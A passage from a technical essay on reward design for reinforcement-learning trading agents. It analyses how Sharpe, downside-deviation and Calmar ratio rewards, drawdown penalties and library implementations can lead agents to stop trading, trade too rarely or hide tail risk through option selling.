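Each group did better on the ratio used as its reward. Neither reward measures drawdowns, but the worst drawdowns among the traders trained on the downside deviation ratio were about half as deep as the worst among those trained on the Sharpe ratio. In one period that Saffell examines closely, the downside deviation trader stayed out of the market during the Sharpe trader's worst losses. When the Sharpe trader began to recover, its large gains kept raising its running standard deviation, whereas the downside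 deviation rose only while the drawdown was getting deeper.

This is good evidence that the downside reward changes behaviour when losses and gains have different shapes. It is weaker evidence of the size of the change, because the 100 trials share only ten price series, all with trends built in for the traders to find. Saffell compares the groups by their ratios and drawdowns, not by profit, so it is unclear how much profit, if any, the traders gave up for shallower drawdowns.

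Saffell ran a test on real prices, using half-hourly quotes of the US dollar-British pound exchange rate from the first eight months of 1996. The differential downside deviation ratio was the only reward. The trader could again be long, short or out of the market. It bought at the higher quoted price and sold at the lower one, so it paid the spread between them on every trade.

The policy was a single tanh unit with 14 adjustable parameters. The program took nine past returns, over periods from 30 minutes to five days, and split each into a positive and a negative part so that the trader could respond differently to rises and falls. It then condensed the resulting 18 signals into 12 inputs. It trained the policy on the first 2,000 half-hours, about two months, and traded the next 480, or two weeks. Then it moved the training window forward and repeated the process until the data ran out.

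Over roughly six months of such trading, the system earned 15% a year with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.3, and traded about once every five hours. That ratio is uncertain, because a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. Saffell cautions that the quotes were indicative, meaning that a bank had displayed them but was not necessarily willing to trade at them, and that the trader may have learned patterns in the quoting that nobody could have exploited. He also notes that the simulation assumed pounds were as easy to trade in the quiet hours as in the busy ones. The experiment had no second trader on the same data, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm.

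### What an agent has to observe before drawdowns can teach it

Saffell chose downside deviation partly because drawdowns are awkward to minimise directly, and Liu and Yang give the same reason. Drawdowns are awkward because they depend on the path the account has taken. The Sharpe and downside rewards need two running averages, while a reward based on the Calmar ratio needs the account's highest value and worst drawdown so far, its growth since the period began and the time left in the period.

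Suppose two accounts are both worth 100, hold the same position and have a worst drawdown of 10% this year. One has just fallen from a peak of 110, and the other is at its peak. The market then falls and both lose 5%. The first account is now 13.6% below its peak, a new maximum drawdown that raises the denominator of its Calmar ratio by more than a third. The second is only 5% below its peak, so its denominator does not change. If the agents observe only recent prices and their positions, their observations and actions are identical but their rewards differ, and the learning algorithm can only treat the difference as noise.

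Designers do leave these facts out. Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025), in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, train an agent to divide money between shares, bonds and a fixed mixture of 60% shares and 40% bonds. As one point of comparison they use a drawdown reward that Wu and colleagues had designed:

$$g_t = \frac{k}{1+e^{-r_t}}\left(e^{\alpha} - e^{\text{MDD}_t}\right),$$

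where $r_t$ is the return, $\text{MDD}_t$ the drawdown, $\alpha$ the drawdown that the designer will tolerate and $k$ a scaling constant. For $\alpha$ they use the largest drawdown of the fixed mixture. The agent receives 19 numbers at each step, which cover recent returns and volatility, its previous allocation and the current trading cost. None of them is the account's peak or drawdown, or the benchmark's, although the sign of the reward depends on which drawdown is larger.

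This formula has a second problem if $\text{MDD}_t$ is the worst drawdown so far, because an agent past its limit can then get a slightly higher reward by losing money. With a tolerance of 15% and a worst drawdown of 20%, the bracket is negative, and a higher return multiplies it by a larger number, which lowers the reward. With $k = 1$, a gain of 3% earns −0.0302, while a loss of 3% that sets no new worst drawdown earns −0.0293.

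### Free risk after a deep drawdown

Because the Calmar ratio uses only the largest drawdown, any later and shallower one is free. These two accounts have the same ratio for the year:

| | Start | | | | End | Largest drawdown | Calmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 99 | 105 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Account 2 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 81 | 105 | 20% | 0.25 |

The second account had another fall of 19%, which did not lower its ratio. Once an agent has lost 20%, the best policy for the rest of the period is to maximise profit and take any risk that is unlikely to take the account more than 20% below its peak.

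Early in the period, the same reward makes the agent extremely cautious. An account that is up 10% with a worst drawdown of 1% has a ratio of 10 before annualisation. If the drawdown deepens to 2%, the ratio halves, and the agent would have to double its profit to restore it. If the worst drawdown is already 20%, another percentage point requires only a twentieth more profit. The agent's appetite for risk therefore depends on its earlier losses in the period, and it resets when a new period begins. Few investors would want that, although a fund manager whose clients look only at the largest drawdown has much the same incentive.

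### Longer records have deeper drawdowns

Suppose an account goes from 100 to 110, falls to 104.5 and ends its first year at 120. The return is 20% and the largest drawdown is 5%, so the Calmar ratio is 4. In the second year the account goes from 120 to 132, falls to 118.8 and ends at 144. The return is again 20%, but the largest drawdown is 10%, so the ratio is 2. Over both years the return is still 20% a year and the largest drawdown is 10%, so the ratio is 2, not 3, the average of the two yearly ratios.

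Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, work out how fast the largest drawdown grows in a standard model, where the logarithm of the account's value follows a steady upward trend of $\mu$ a year with random fluctuations of volatility $\sigma$. Over a long record of $T$ years, the expected largest drawdown, measured in logarithms, is approximately

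$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{2\mu^2 T}{\sigma^2}\right) + 0.577\right].$$

Each doubling of the record's length adds the same amount. In their example, which resembles the S&P 500 with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the worst drawdown has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 52.3% over ten years, and the same chance of exceeding 70.5% over 100 years.

Dividing the yearly trend $\mu$ by this expected drawdown gives a typical Calmar ratio. If cash pays nothing and $S = \mu/\sigma$ is the yearly Sharpe ratio, the result is

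$$\text{Calmar} \approx \frac{2S^2}{\ln(2S^2T)+0.577}.$$

A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 can expect a Calmar ratio of about 0.56 over ten years and 0.34 over a hundred, with no change in skill. An agent trained in one-year episodes and tested over ten years should therefore have a lower Calmar ratio in testing, even if it trades just as well.

CFA Institute's *Sculpting Investment Portfolios* (2013) warns that investors can compare Calmar ratios only over identical periods, because no simple factor converts the ratio from one period to another as the square root of time does for the Sharpe ratio. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya had proposed a more complicated conversion, based on the expected drawdown, in *Maximum Drawdown* (2004). In practice the periods vary widely. *Diversified reward-risk parity in portfolio construction* (2021) chooses holdings using a six-month window, where Young used 36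 months, and then evaluates the resulting portfolio over its entire history.

Measured drawdown also depends on how often the account is valued. An account worth 100 on one Friday, 94 on the following Tuesday and 99 that Friday has a drawdown of 6% on daily values and 1% on weekly ones. Harding points out in *The pros and cons of drawdown as a statistical measure of risk* that funds valued daily can look worse than funds valued less often for this reason. Likewise, an agent that records its account value every hour can receive a larger drawdown penalty than one that makes the same trades but records it once a week.

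### An agent trained on an expected drawdown

Almahdi and Yang (2017), in *An adaptive portfolio trading system*, trained traders on a version of the Calmar ratio with Moody's recurrent algorithm. They focused on drawdowns because, they argued, large ones make clients withdraw their money. The traders could take long and short positions in a set of heavily traded exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that investors can buy like a single share. According to *An Automated Portfolio Trading System with Feature Preprocessing and Recurrent Reinforcement Learning (2021)*, the agent learned a trading signal for each fund, and a softmax, a fixed function that turns any set of numbers into shares that add up to one, converted the signals into portfolio weights.

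*An adaptive portfolio trading system* compares the Sharpe ratio, the Calmar ratio and the Sterling ratio, which is similar to the Calmar, as rewards over five years. Almahdi and Yang report that the Calmar reward gave the best returns, and that portfolios with variable weights beat equally weighted ones at several levels of trading cost. They also added a stop-loss rule under which the system left the market when volatility was high and was retrained before it returned. This made the portfolio more resilient to trading costs.

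However, Almahdi and Yang divided by the expected largest drawdown, not the account's actual largest drawdown. The recurrent algorithm needs a reward with a smooth derivative, and the actual largest drawdown does not have one, since it stays constant for long stretches and then jumps. They calculated the expected value with a formula that Magdon-Ismail and Atiya had helped to derive from the same standard model that Bermin and Holm use.

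This solves the problem of the hidden peak, but it also removes most of what distinguishes the Calmar ratio from the Sharpe ratio. In the model, the expected drawdown depends only on the average return, the volatility and the length of the record. The resulting Calmar ratio, as in the approximation above, depends only on the Sharpe ratio and the length. Of two profitable records of equal length, the one with the higher Sharpe ratio also has the higher Calmar ratio. The order of the losses has no effect, and a large gain again counts as risk because it raises the volatility.

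If the program estimated the average and the volatility in the same way for both rewards, the Sharpe and Calmar traders were pursuing the same goal, and something else must explain their different results. The cause may be that the Calmar reward changes the size of each learning step. The difference may also be due to chance, because a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45. *A constrained portfolio trading system using particle swarm algorithm*, a follow-up by the same researchers, applied a Calmar reward to stocks in the S&P 100 and again reported a better trade-off between risk and return than with the Sharpe ratio.

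### Subtracting increases in drawdown

A more recent design keeps the differential Sharpe ratio and adds a separate charge for drawdowns. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, built a simulator in which large orders move prices against the trader. The agent in their main environment trades the stocks of the Nasdaq 100 index once a day and receives

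$$g_t = s\left[D_t - \lambda\,(\Delta \text{DD}_t)^2\right], \qquad \Delta\text{DD}_t = \max(0,\ \text{DD}_t - \text{DD}_{t-1}),$$

where $D_t$ is the differential Sharpe ratio, $\text{DD}_t$ the drawdown at step $t$, $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty and $s$ a scaling factor.

If the account goes through 100, 98, 96, 97, 95 and 101, its drawdowns are 0, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 0%. The drawdown increases three times, by two percentage points each time, so the squared increases add up to 12. The recovery to 97 and the new high at 101 add nothing to the penalty. Unlike the Calmar ratio, this penalty applies to every new fall, even if the account has already had a deeper drawdown.

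A little algebra shows what the penalty really measures. When an account that is already below its peak by a fraction $\text{DD}_{t-1}$ has a negative return $R_t$, its drawdown increases by $(1-\text{DD}_{t-1})\,|R_t|$. The penalty for a loss is therefore

$$\lambda\,(1-\text{DD}_{t-1})^2\,R_t^2.$$

This penalty is the squared loss used in the downside deviation, discounted when the account is already below its peak. A loss at the peak has full weight, and the same percentage loss 20% below the peak has 64% of that weight. The penalty depends heavily on the speed of the decline. A crash from 100 to 80 in one day adds 400 squared points, while a slide to 80 over 20 days, at one point a day, adds only 20. The penalty would therefore give little protection to an investor who fears a long decline. The agent's inputs include neither its peak nor its drawdown, but this omission matters much less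 here than with a Calmar reward, because the drawdown only changes the discount.

The effect of the penalty depends almost entirely on $\lambda$. With returns written as fractions, a 3% loss at the peak has a square of 0.0009, while the daily trader's differential Sharpe ratio for the same loss is −3.26. The penalty would be as large as the differential Sharpe ratio at a $\lambda$ of about 3,600 and negligible at a $\lambda$ of 1.

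The printed formula for $D_t$ also differs from the original. In the earlier notation, Abbade and Costa give $z - \tfrac{S}{2}z^2$, but the derivation gives $z - \tfrac{S}{2}(z^2-1)$. For a trader whose running averages match its strategy, the original averages zero per step and the printed version averages $-S/2$. If their program follows the printed version, a good running ratio slightly reduces the agent's reward every day. With a memory of 100 days, raising the daily ratio from 0 to 0.05 adds a total of about 5 to the reward, and the daily deductions cancel that in little more than a year.

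Abbade and Costa used a search program to tune $\lambda$, the memory of the Sharpe ratio, the scaling factor and the settings of the learning algorithms for the best Sharpe ratio on data outside the training period. They then tested the agents on prices from 2025, and the best agent gained 34%, compared with 19% for an equally weighted index fund. They did not run the same agent with and without the drawdown penalty, so the penalty's contribution to that result is unknown. They note that the tuned settings sometimes made drawdowns deeper while improving the Sharpe ratio.

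## Agents that stop trading or hold almost no risk

A trader can avoid every penalty for volatility, losses and drawdowns by holding cash. Some trained agents learn a no-trade policy, which holds cash or a tiny position in nearly every state. Their designers then have to work out whether training failed or the agent correctly found nothing worth trading.

An agent may stop trading or take almost no risk for four reasons. Two of them can occur just as easily when the reward is raw profit. The agent's early random trades may lose so much to trading costs that it stops experimenting, or there may be no trade that earns more than it costs. The other two depend on using a ratio as the reward. The differential Sharpe ratio may give the agent a positive reward for doing nothing, or the designer may have counted interest on cash as trading profit.

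### Early trading at random

An agent starts by choosing actions more or less at random, and it loses money to trading costs as it does so. If it picks long, short or cash with equal probability at every step, its position changes by 8/9 of a unit on average. With trading costs of 0.02% and a decision every 15 minutes in a market that never closes, it loses about 1.7% of its account per day, whereas holding cash loses nothing. As the agent cuts back on random actions, it tries fewer trades and is less likely to find good ones. Pippas and colleagues list the cost of exploration among the main difficulties of using reinforcement learning in finance.

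The problem is worse when a good trade takes time to pay off. Suppose a signal predicts a gain of 0.05% a day for ten days, and it costs 0.1% to open a position and 0.1% to close it. Holding for all ten days earns 0.3% after costs. But an agent that still acts at random will usually close the position after a day or two, at a loss. It then learns that opening such positions is a mistake, which is true as long as it keeps closing them so early.

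Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, studied trained agents in a simulated market where they could calculate the best policy. A slowly changing signal predicted part of each return, and a trade cost 1.5 times the average gain the signal offered over one step, so a typical trade had to last several steps to be profitable. They trained 50 agents with PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, using profit minus trading costs as the reward. They counted an agent as wrongly inactive if more than 10% of the available benefit from trading lay in states where it almost always left its position unchanged.

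Of the 50 agents that could see the signal exactly, 11 were wrongly inactive. They fell short of the best policy by 0.356 per step, compared with 0.030 for the other 39. When the researchers added noise as large as the signal, 49 of 50 agents appeared wrongly inactive compared with a policy that used the whole history of observations. That number fell to 38 when the comparison accounted for the agents seeing only the latest observation. In a separate group of 50 agents, which received a filtered signal that combined past observations in the best way, 23 were wrongly inactive, so some of the inactivity came from poor information.

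Zeng and colleagues then changed one decision at a time in the agents with the noisy signal. When an agent made a recommended trade before returning to its old policy, 99.3% of the missed benefit turned into a loss. But all 50 agents improved when they followed the recommended rule at every step. Several decisions had to change together, and an algorithm that searches for improvements close to its current policy can easily miss such a change. This fits the explanation based on early random trading, although an audit of trained agents can't show how they became inactive.

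### A reward for going flat after losses

For a return of zero, the differential Sharpe ratio is

$$D = -\frac{S\,(1+S^2)}{2},$$

where $S$ is the running Sharpe ratio. If the agent has been losing money, $S$ is negative and the reward for holding cash is positive. The past losses fade from the running averages, so the ratio climbs back towards zero without a single good trade. The differential downside deviation ratio has the same property, since its value at a zero return is $-A/(2d)$, which is positive whenever the running average return $A$ is negative.

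An agent that chooses its position at random every day, in an asset with a daily standard deviation of 1% and trading costs of 0.1%, loses about 0.09% a day with a standard deviation of about 0.82%. Its running ratio settles near −0.11. After that, its average reward for trading at random is zero, because the running averages already include the losses. If it switches to cash, it receives a reward of about 0.055 on the first day. With an adaptation rate of $\eta = 0.01$, this reward halves about every 139 days and adds up to about 11 over a long period in cash.

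Under this reward, holding cash scores higher than continuing to trade as badly as before, but cash may not be the best choice. If the size of the bets stays the same, trading earns a higher reward than cash whenever its expected Sharpe ratio per step is above roughly $S/2$. The random trader would get a higher reward by switching to a policy with a ratio of −0.04 than by going flat, even though that policy still loses money. An agent with a real edge that has been unlucky also gets a higher reward by continuing to trade. Agents are most likely to go flat when they have not yet found anything much better than random trading, which is common early in training.

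### Interest counted as profit

In an earlier example, a trader whose interest on cash counted as profit tripled its Sharpe ratio by trading at a tenth of its normal size. The ratio grows without limit as the size approaches zero. If cash pays a steady 0.02% a day and the program doesn't subtract a risk-free rate, a trader that holds only cash has a mean daily return of 0.02% and a standard deviation of zero, so calculating the ratio means dividing by zero.

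How quickly an agent benefits from moving to cash depends on the version of the ratio. If the ratio is computed over a 20-day window, the old volatility drops out after 20 days in cash. With the differential Sharpe ratio, it takes much longer to fade. Suppose a trader earns 0.07% a day including interest, with a standard deviation of 1%, then moves entirely into cash. At $\eta = 0.01$, its running ratio falls from 0.070 to 0.063 over the first 91 days, returns to 0.070 after 182 days, reaches about 0.2 after 458 days and keeps growing. Moving to cash is therefore a small loss for an algorithm that considers only the immediate reward, but an enormous gain for one that gives enough weight to rewards several years away.

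Programmers often use a floor, a small number that keeps the denominator above zero. TensorTrade, an open-source library for building trading agents, adds 0.000000001 to the standard deviation in its Sharpe reward. Abbade and Costa set a minimum for the variance in their differential Sharpe ratio. A floor lowers the score of tiny positions because their average return shrinks with position size while the floor stays the same. The table shows the effect for the same trader, first with interest counted as profit and then with interest subtracted.

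| Floor added | Full size, interest counted | 1% size, interest counted | Cash, interest counted | Full size, interest subtracted | 1% size, interest subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001% | 0.070 | 2.05 | 200,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.01% | 0.069 | 1.03 | 2.0 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.1% | 0.064 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 0.5% | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.0010 |

The first row has TensorTrade's floor, written as a percentage. This floor prevents division by zero but has no visible effect on a position at 1% of normal size. When interest counts as profit, the reward ranks the full-sized trader above cash only if the floor exceeds 0.4%, which is two fifths of the trader's standard deviation. With a floor that large, the reward depends much more on position size and is no longer close to a Sharpe ratio.

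TensorTrade's default settings can also reward an agent for collecting interest without trading. The risk-free rate is zero unless the designer changes it, and the code uses changes in the account's value in money, not proportional returns. An agent that never trades and has always received a fixed 2 dollars of interest a day would get a reward of about two billion. If the simulated account pays no interest, which is a common simplification, an agent that never trades gets exactly zero.

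Other programs cap the ratio or return no number. TorchTrade's *Reward Functions* describes a running Sharpe reward that the library limits to between −10 and 10, and calls it "unstable early". The limit stops a single reward from outweighing the rest, but an agent that only collects steady interest still earns the maximum of 10 at every step, so an agent that takes risk can't score higher. NautilusTrader, a trading platform, returns "not a number" when the standard deviation is close to zero, and its tests include a case with ten identical returns of 1%. That is sensible in a performance report, but in training a single such value can spread through the calculations and make all of the policy's parameters unusable, so the program has to replace it with another value.

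### One lucky trade

An agent can also earn a good ratio by trading once. Suppose it makes a single gain of size $g$ in $T$ steps and earns zero on all the others, with no interest or trading costs. The mean return is $g/T$ and the sample standard deviation is $g/\sqrt{T}$, so

$$\text{Sharpe ratio per step} = \frac{g/T}{g/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

If an agent makes a gain on one day and has zero returns on the others, the size of the gain cancels out of the Sharpe ratio, so a gain of 0.001% scores the same as a gain of 10%. Over 252 trading days, the annualized ratio is 1.0, which many investors would consider good. Over a 20-day window it is about 3.5, and the agent receives that score for 20 days in a row while the gain remains in the window. Short windows also inflate the scores of agents that trade every day, but here the whole score comes from a single gain.

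The account never loses money, so the downside deviation and the largest drawdown are both zero. The Sortino and Calmar ratios are therefore infinite, or undefined if the program doesn't allow division by zero. With trading costs, both ratios become finite but still aren't sensible. If the agent pays 0.1% to open a position one day, then gains 1% and pays 0.1% to close it the next day, the account grows by 0.8% over the year. The yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.88, while the Sortino and Calmar ratios are both about 8.

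A mistake in TensorTrade's Sortino code makes the score finite even without costs. The code squares the returns below the target but leaves the gains in the same list, then takes the square root of the list's standard deviation. Gains therefore count as risk. For a single lucky trade, the score grows with the square root of the gain, so an agent can double its score by making the position four times as large.

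If an agent's only reward is the Sharpe ratio at the end of the year, an early win gives it a reason to hold cash for the rest of the year. Suppose its first daily trade earns one standard deviation. If it then stops, it ends the year with a ratio of 1.0. If it has no skill and keeps trading every day at the same size, its expected ratio is about 0.06. Even with a true yearly ratio of 0.5, its expected ratio if it continues is only about 0.56. Luck alone does not teach an agent to trade rarely, because an equal loss followed by no trading would score −1.0, and the two outcomes average out.

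### The first trade after a long flat spell

The running averages $A$ and $B$ both shrink by the factor $1-\eta$ on every flat day. When the agent finally trades again, the program compares the return with a standard deviation that has almost disappeared. For the daily trader of the earlier examples, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.05 per day and $\eta = 0.01$, the differential Sharpe ratio for a gain of 1% changes like this:

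| Flat days before the trade | Running standard deviation | D for a gain of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.95 |
| 250 | 0.29% | 3.4 |
| 500 | 0.08% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 148 |

After 500 flat days, a 0.1% gain earns a reward of 1.2, more than a 1% gain did before the agent went flat. Losses receive equally exaggerated penalties. An agent that resumes trading after a long break can therefore change its whole policy because of one random price movement.

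After 1,000 days, most of the reward is approximation error. The approximation puts the rise in the running ratio at 1.48, but the exact ratio rises only from almost zero to 0.10. Setting a minimum standard deviation works well here. With a minimum of 0.1%, the reward for a 1% gain cannot exceed about 10, and the minimum has no effect while the agent trades normally.

### When not trading is correct

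*AllocFlow* (2026) includes a short proof that an agent with no edge should hold nothing. The agent starts in cash, and its objective for one period is its portfolio's expected return, minus a trading cost proportional to position size, minus a penalty for risk. If no asset's expected return, up or down, exceeds the cost of trading it, no position has a positive expected profit, even before the risk penalty. For example, if three assets have expected returns of 0.05%, −0.08% and 0.03% and trading costs 0.1%, no combination of long and short positions can make money on average.

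The proof covers a single period, so it is too strict for an agent that can hold a position longer. A return of 0.05% a day doesn't cover the trading cost on the first day, but it may over ten days, as in the earlier example. To tell whether inactivity is correct, a designer has to compare the cost of a trade with the expected return over the whole holding period.

Not trading appears to have been the right choice in a recent Bitcoin example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading, from Scratch*, quantjourney built a small Q-learning agent that could be long, short or flat. It observed its position and how far the price was from its recent average, which gave only 27 possible states. quantjourney trained ten agents with different random seeds on 15-minute Bitcoin prices from late December 2025 to May 2026, with trading costs of 0.02%, and tested them on the following seven weeks. Nine made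 no trades, and the tenth made 680 and lost 5.7%.

The reward was the return minus trading costs, so ratio rewards are not the only ones that can lead to inactivity. All ten agents did better than holding Bitcoin, which fell by 10.6%, but quantjourney rightly calls this comparison meaningless, because any agent that stayed in cash would have done so too.

quantjourney concludes that the agents had found no edge after costs. To support this, the post shows that the same kind of agent could learn on artificial prices that tended to return to their average. There it was in the market 23% of the time and gained 32.5% over 950 test steps. However, that test was very easy. When the artificial price was a typical distance from its average, the expected move back was about 0.16% per step, or 16 times the trading cost of 0.01%. The test shows that the program works, but a much weaker edge in Bitcoin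 could still have escaped it.

Inactivity is common among market-making agents as well. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and can avoid trading by making both offers unattractive. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), an agent rewarded with realised profit earned zero reward for long periods, probably because it had set its prices too far apart for anyone to accept. A second agent, trained with an extra penalty term, earned consistently more in the same market, so the first agent had failed to make profitable trades that were available. The market makers in *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) also chose most often not to trade, and a penalty for holding inventory made this worse. The researchers note that their reward did not adjust for the volume traded, so an agent could avoid losses entirely by never trading.

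Profit-based rewards can also lead agents to trade too much. Zeng and colleagues tested 50 PPO agents on minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2025 and added a rule that sometimes forced them to take a position and hold it for an hour. The rule improved the daily result by 1.35 percentage points on average, almost entirely by reducing the agents' trading costs.

None of these experiments compares ratio rewards with raw profit. The ratios' formulas give agents extra reasons to hold cash, but no published study appears to have trained many agents under each type of reward, with everything else the same, and counted how many stop trading.

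### Remedies

The most important fix for a ratio reward is to subtract the interest that the simulated account pays on cash. StockTrak's *How is the Sharpe Ratio calculated?* describes a trading simulation that uses this interest as its default risk-free rate. An account holding only cash then has zero excess return and zero standard deviation, and the program can define its ratio as zero. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025), a theoretical paper, goes further. It subtracts the highest reward available without risk, then assigns a very large artificial variance to every riskless policy so that its algorithm never selects one. This is useful for finding the best risky policy, but a trader with no edge should be allowed to choose cash.

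If the reward is raw profit, subtracting what the agent would have earned by doing nothing can make learning easier. It does not change which policy is best, because the amount is the same whatever the agent does. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) studies a solar power producer that trades electricity before delivery. If the producer doesn't trade, it still receives or pays money for the difference between its promised and actual output. When prices are high, these payments are so large that they hide the profit from good trades, and doing nothing becomes what the researchers call an "artificial attractor". They subtract the payments from the reward, so that doing nothing earns zero and a good trade earns a clearly positive reward.

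A designer can also measure returns relative to a market index. Cash is then risky, because the agent falls behind whenever the index rises. But holding the index becomes the safe choice, because it gives a relative return of zero with no volatility. An agent that deviates very slightly from the index can produce the same near-zero denominators as a tiny trading position.

*Trading-R1* (2025) uses an index differently, to train a language model that recommends whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. The model earns a reward for "hold" if the stock's return ends up close to the market's, and a penalty if it doesn't. With a neutral band of 1% and the maximum penalty reached at 5%, a difference of 0.5% earns half the full reward, while a difference of 3% brings half the full penalty. This discourages the model from always answering "hold". However, the penalty depends on the stock's actual return,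 so the model will often be penalized for answering "hold" on a volatile stock, even when that was the right answer because no one could have predicted the move.

A cruder solution is to add a bonus for trading or holding a position. TensorTrade's *Reward Scheme* describes a reward of −1 for each step without a position, 1 for holding one and 2 for buying. If the reward for selling is only the profit from the sale, an agent can collect about 1 point per step by buying once and never selling. It can get the same average by buying and selling on alternate steps at no profit. Unless profits are large compared with these points, the agent gains little by responding to prices.

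Nawaz (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework to Minimize Reward Latency in Quantitative Trading*, tested a penalty for inactivity on hourly prices of one stock, Yandex. The agent lost 0, 1, 3 or 5 points for each "hold" after the third in a row. With a deep Q-network, raising the penalty from 0 to 5 increased the number of actions from 500 to 610 after 7,000 training episodes, and from 900 to 3,600 after 10,000. The effect on profit is unclear because the reported results are inconsistent. In the results table, the largest penalty has the highest profit, 1,400 compared with 350 for no penalty, but according to the description of the corresponding chart, the largest penalty performed worst and lost money throughout.

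Trading more often does not show that an agent trades well. An agent with no edge can avoid Nawaz's penalty by making a pointless trade every fourth step. In *JaxMARL-HFT*, a version that forced the market maker to submit orders at every step appeared to perform much worse than one that let it stay out.

If the cause is early random trading, the designer can start with an agent that already trades. *AllocFlow* biases its first portfolios towards useful trades for this reason. This is especially important for algorithms that draw several portfolios for the same situation and reward each one relative to the group's average. If all of the portfolios are empty, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from comparing them. However, some of the alternative designs in *AllocFlow* still ended up with empty portfolios even after first learning to imitate trades.

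To find out which explanation applies, a designer can train the agent on artificial prices with a known edge. This can also expose mistakes in the reward. *RL Trading Agent Can't Learn Sensible Behavior*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, describes an agent that traded at random times even though the price followed a simple wave. In the simplified code that accompanies the post, the agent's reward at every step it holds is its whole profit since the purchase, so the same gain is rewarded repeatedly. When the position is losing, the agent can choose "enter" again, which keeps the position open and gives a reward of zero instead of a penalty. It can therefore buy at almost any time, avoid the penalty until the price recovers and then collect repeated rewards, so the poor timing may be partly a sensible response to a faulty reward.

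A good test uses artificial prices with an edge about as weak as the designer expects in the real market, and repeats the training at several levels of trading cost. quantjourney suggests raising the cost from 0.01% to 0.05% and then to 0.2%. The designer knows how the prices were made, so they can calculate the cost at which even the best policy should stop trading. Training has failed if the agent stops well below that cost. If the agent stops close to that cost, its inactivity on real prices is much better evidence that there was nothing worth trading.

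## Option selling and smoothed prices: raising the ratio by hiding risk

A trader can lower an account's measured volatility while its risk stays the same or grows. One way is to collect small, steady gains in exchange for bearing a rare large loss, as an insurer does. Another is to hold assets whose recorded prices lag behind their real value.

### Steady gains and a rare crash

Suppose a strategy earns 1% in a month with probability 0.99 and loses 50% with probability 0.01, while cash earns nothing. The average return is 0.49% a month and the standard deviation is 5.07%, which gives a mediocre annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.33. But about 70% of 36-month records contain no loss. In those records the standard deviation, the downside deviation and the largest drawdown are all zero, so all three ratios are infinite.

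If returns in the good months have a standard deviation of 0.5%, a 36-month record without a crash has a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 7, and one with a single crash has a ratio of about −0.2. A record of this length almost never gives a ratio close to the true 0.33.

A windowed ratio reward favours this strategy even if crashes occur in the training data at their true frequency. With a 12-month window, the reward is about 2 each month while the window contains no crash. A crash in the window lowers it only to −0.22, because the crash raises the standard deviation as well as lowering the mean. Even a 90% loss would lower it only to −0.25. The strategy's average reward is about 1.9, while a trader with normally distributed returns and a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, three times this strategy's, would average about 0.31.

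By contrast, if the running ratio is 2 per month when the account loses 50%, the differential Sharpe ratio gives a reward of about −10,500. With an adaptation rate of 0.08, the exact running ratio falls only from 2 to −0.22. The approximation happens to protect the investor here because it exaggerates the fall. That protection depends on a crash occurring in training and on the program passing on the full penalty. Limiting every reward to between −10 and 10, a common way to stabilise learning, removes 99.9% of the penalty.

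### The returns with the highest Sharpe ratio

Even when the true probabilities are known, the Sharpe ratio has the weakness of counting the difference between a good year and an even better one as risk. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with imaginary analysts who know which companies in each industry will do best over the coming year. Buying the better half and shorting the worse half would have earned an average of 64% a year from 1981 to 1999, and at least 46% in every year, yet the yearly Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26. If the analysts could have thrown away every gain above 46%, their ratio would have been infinite.

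Options let a trader sell those large gains instead of discarding them. A put option pays its owner the amount by which an index ends below a set level, called the strike, and a call option pays the amount by which it ends above the strike. Suppose an index at 100 will end the year at 80, 100 or 120, and cash earns no interest. With a strike of 100, the put pays 20 if the index falls, the call pays 20 if it rises, and each costs 4. A fall has a 10% probability, so the put pays 2 on average, but investors will overpay for protection against a crash. A rise has a 30% probability, so the call pays 6 on average.

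A trader who owns the index and sells half a put and half a call collects 4 at the start, then pays out 10 if the index moves in either direction:

| | Fall (10%) | No change (60%) | Rise (30%) | Mean | Standard deviation | Sharpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | −20% | 0% | +20% | 4% | 12.0% | 0.33 |
| Index with options sold | −26% | +4% | +14% | 4% | 11.0% | 0.37 |

The second portfolio has the same average return and a higher Sharpe ratio, although it loses more in a crash. It is also the best possible portfolio by this measure. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the Sharpe ratio is highest when the excess return in each outcome $i$ is

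$$x_i = \bar x + \frac{\bar x}{S_*^2}\left(1-\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right), \qquad S_*^2 = \sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i} - 1,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the outcome, $\bar x$ the average excess return and $S_*$ the highest attainable ratio. The price $q_i$ is what a claim that pays 1 in that outcome costs today, adjusted for interest. In the example the prices are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the formula gives exactly the returns in the second row. The best portfolio does badly wherever protection is expensive compared with the chance of needing it, which usually means in a crash.

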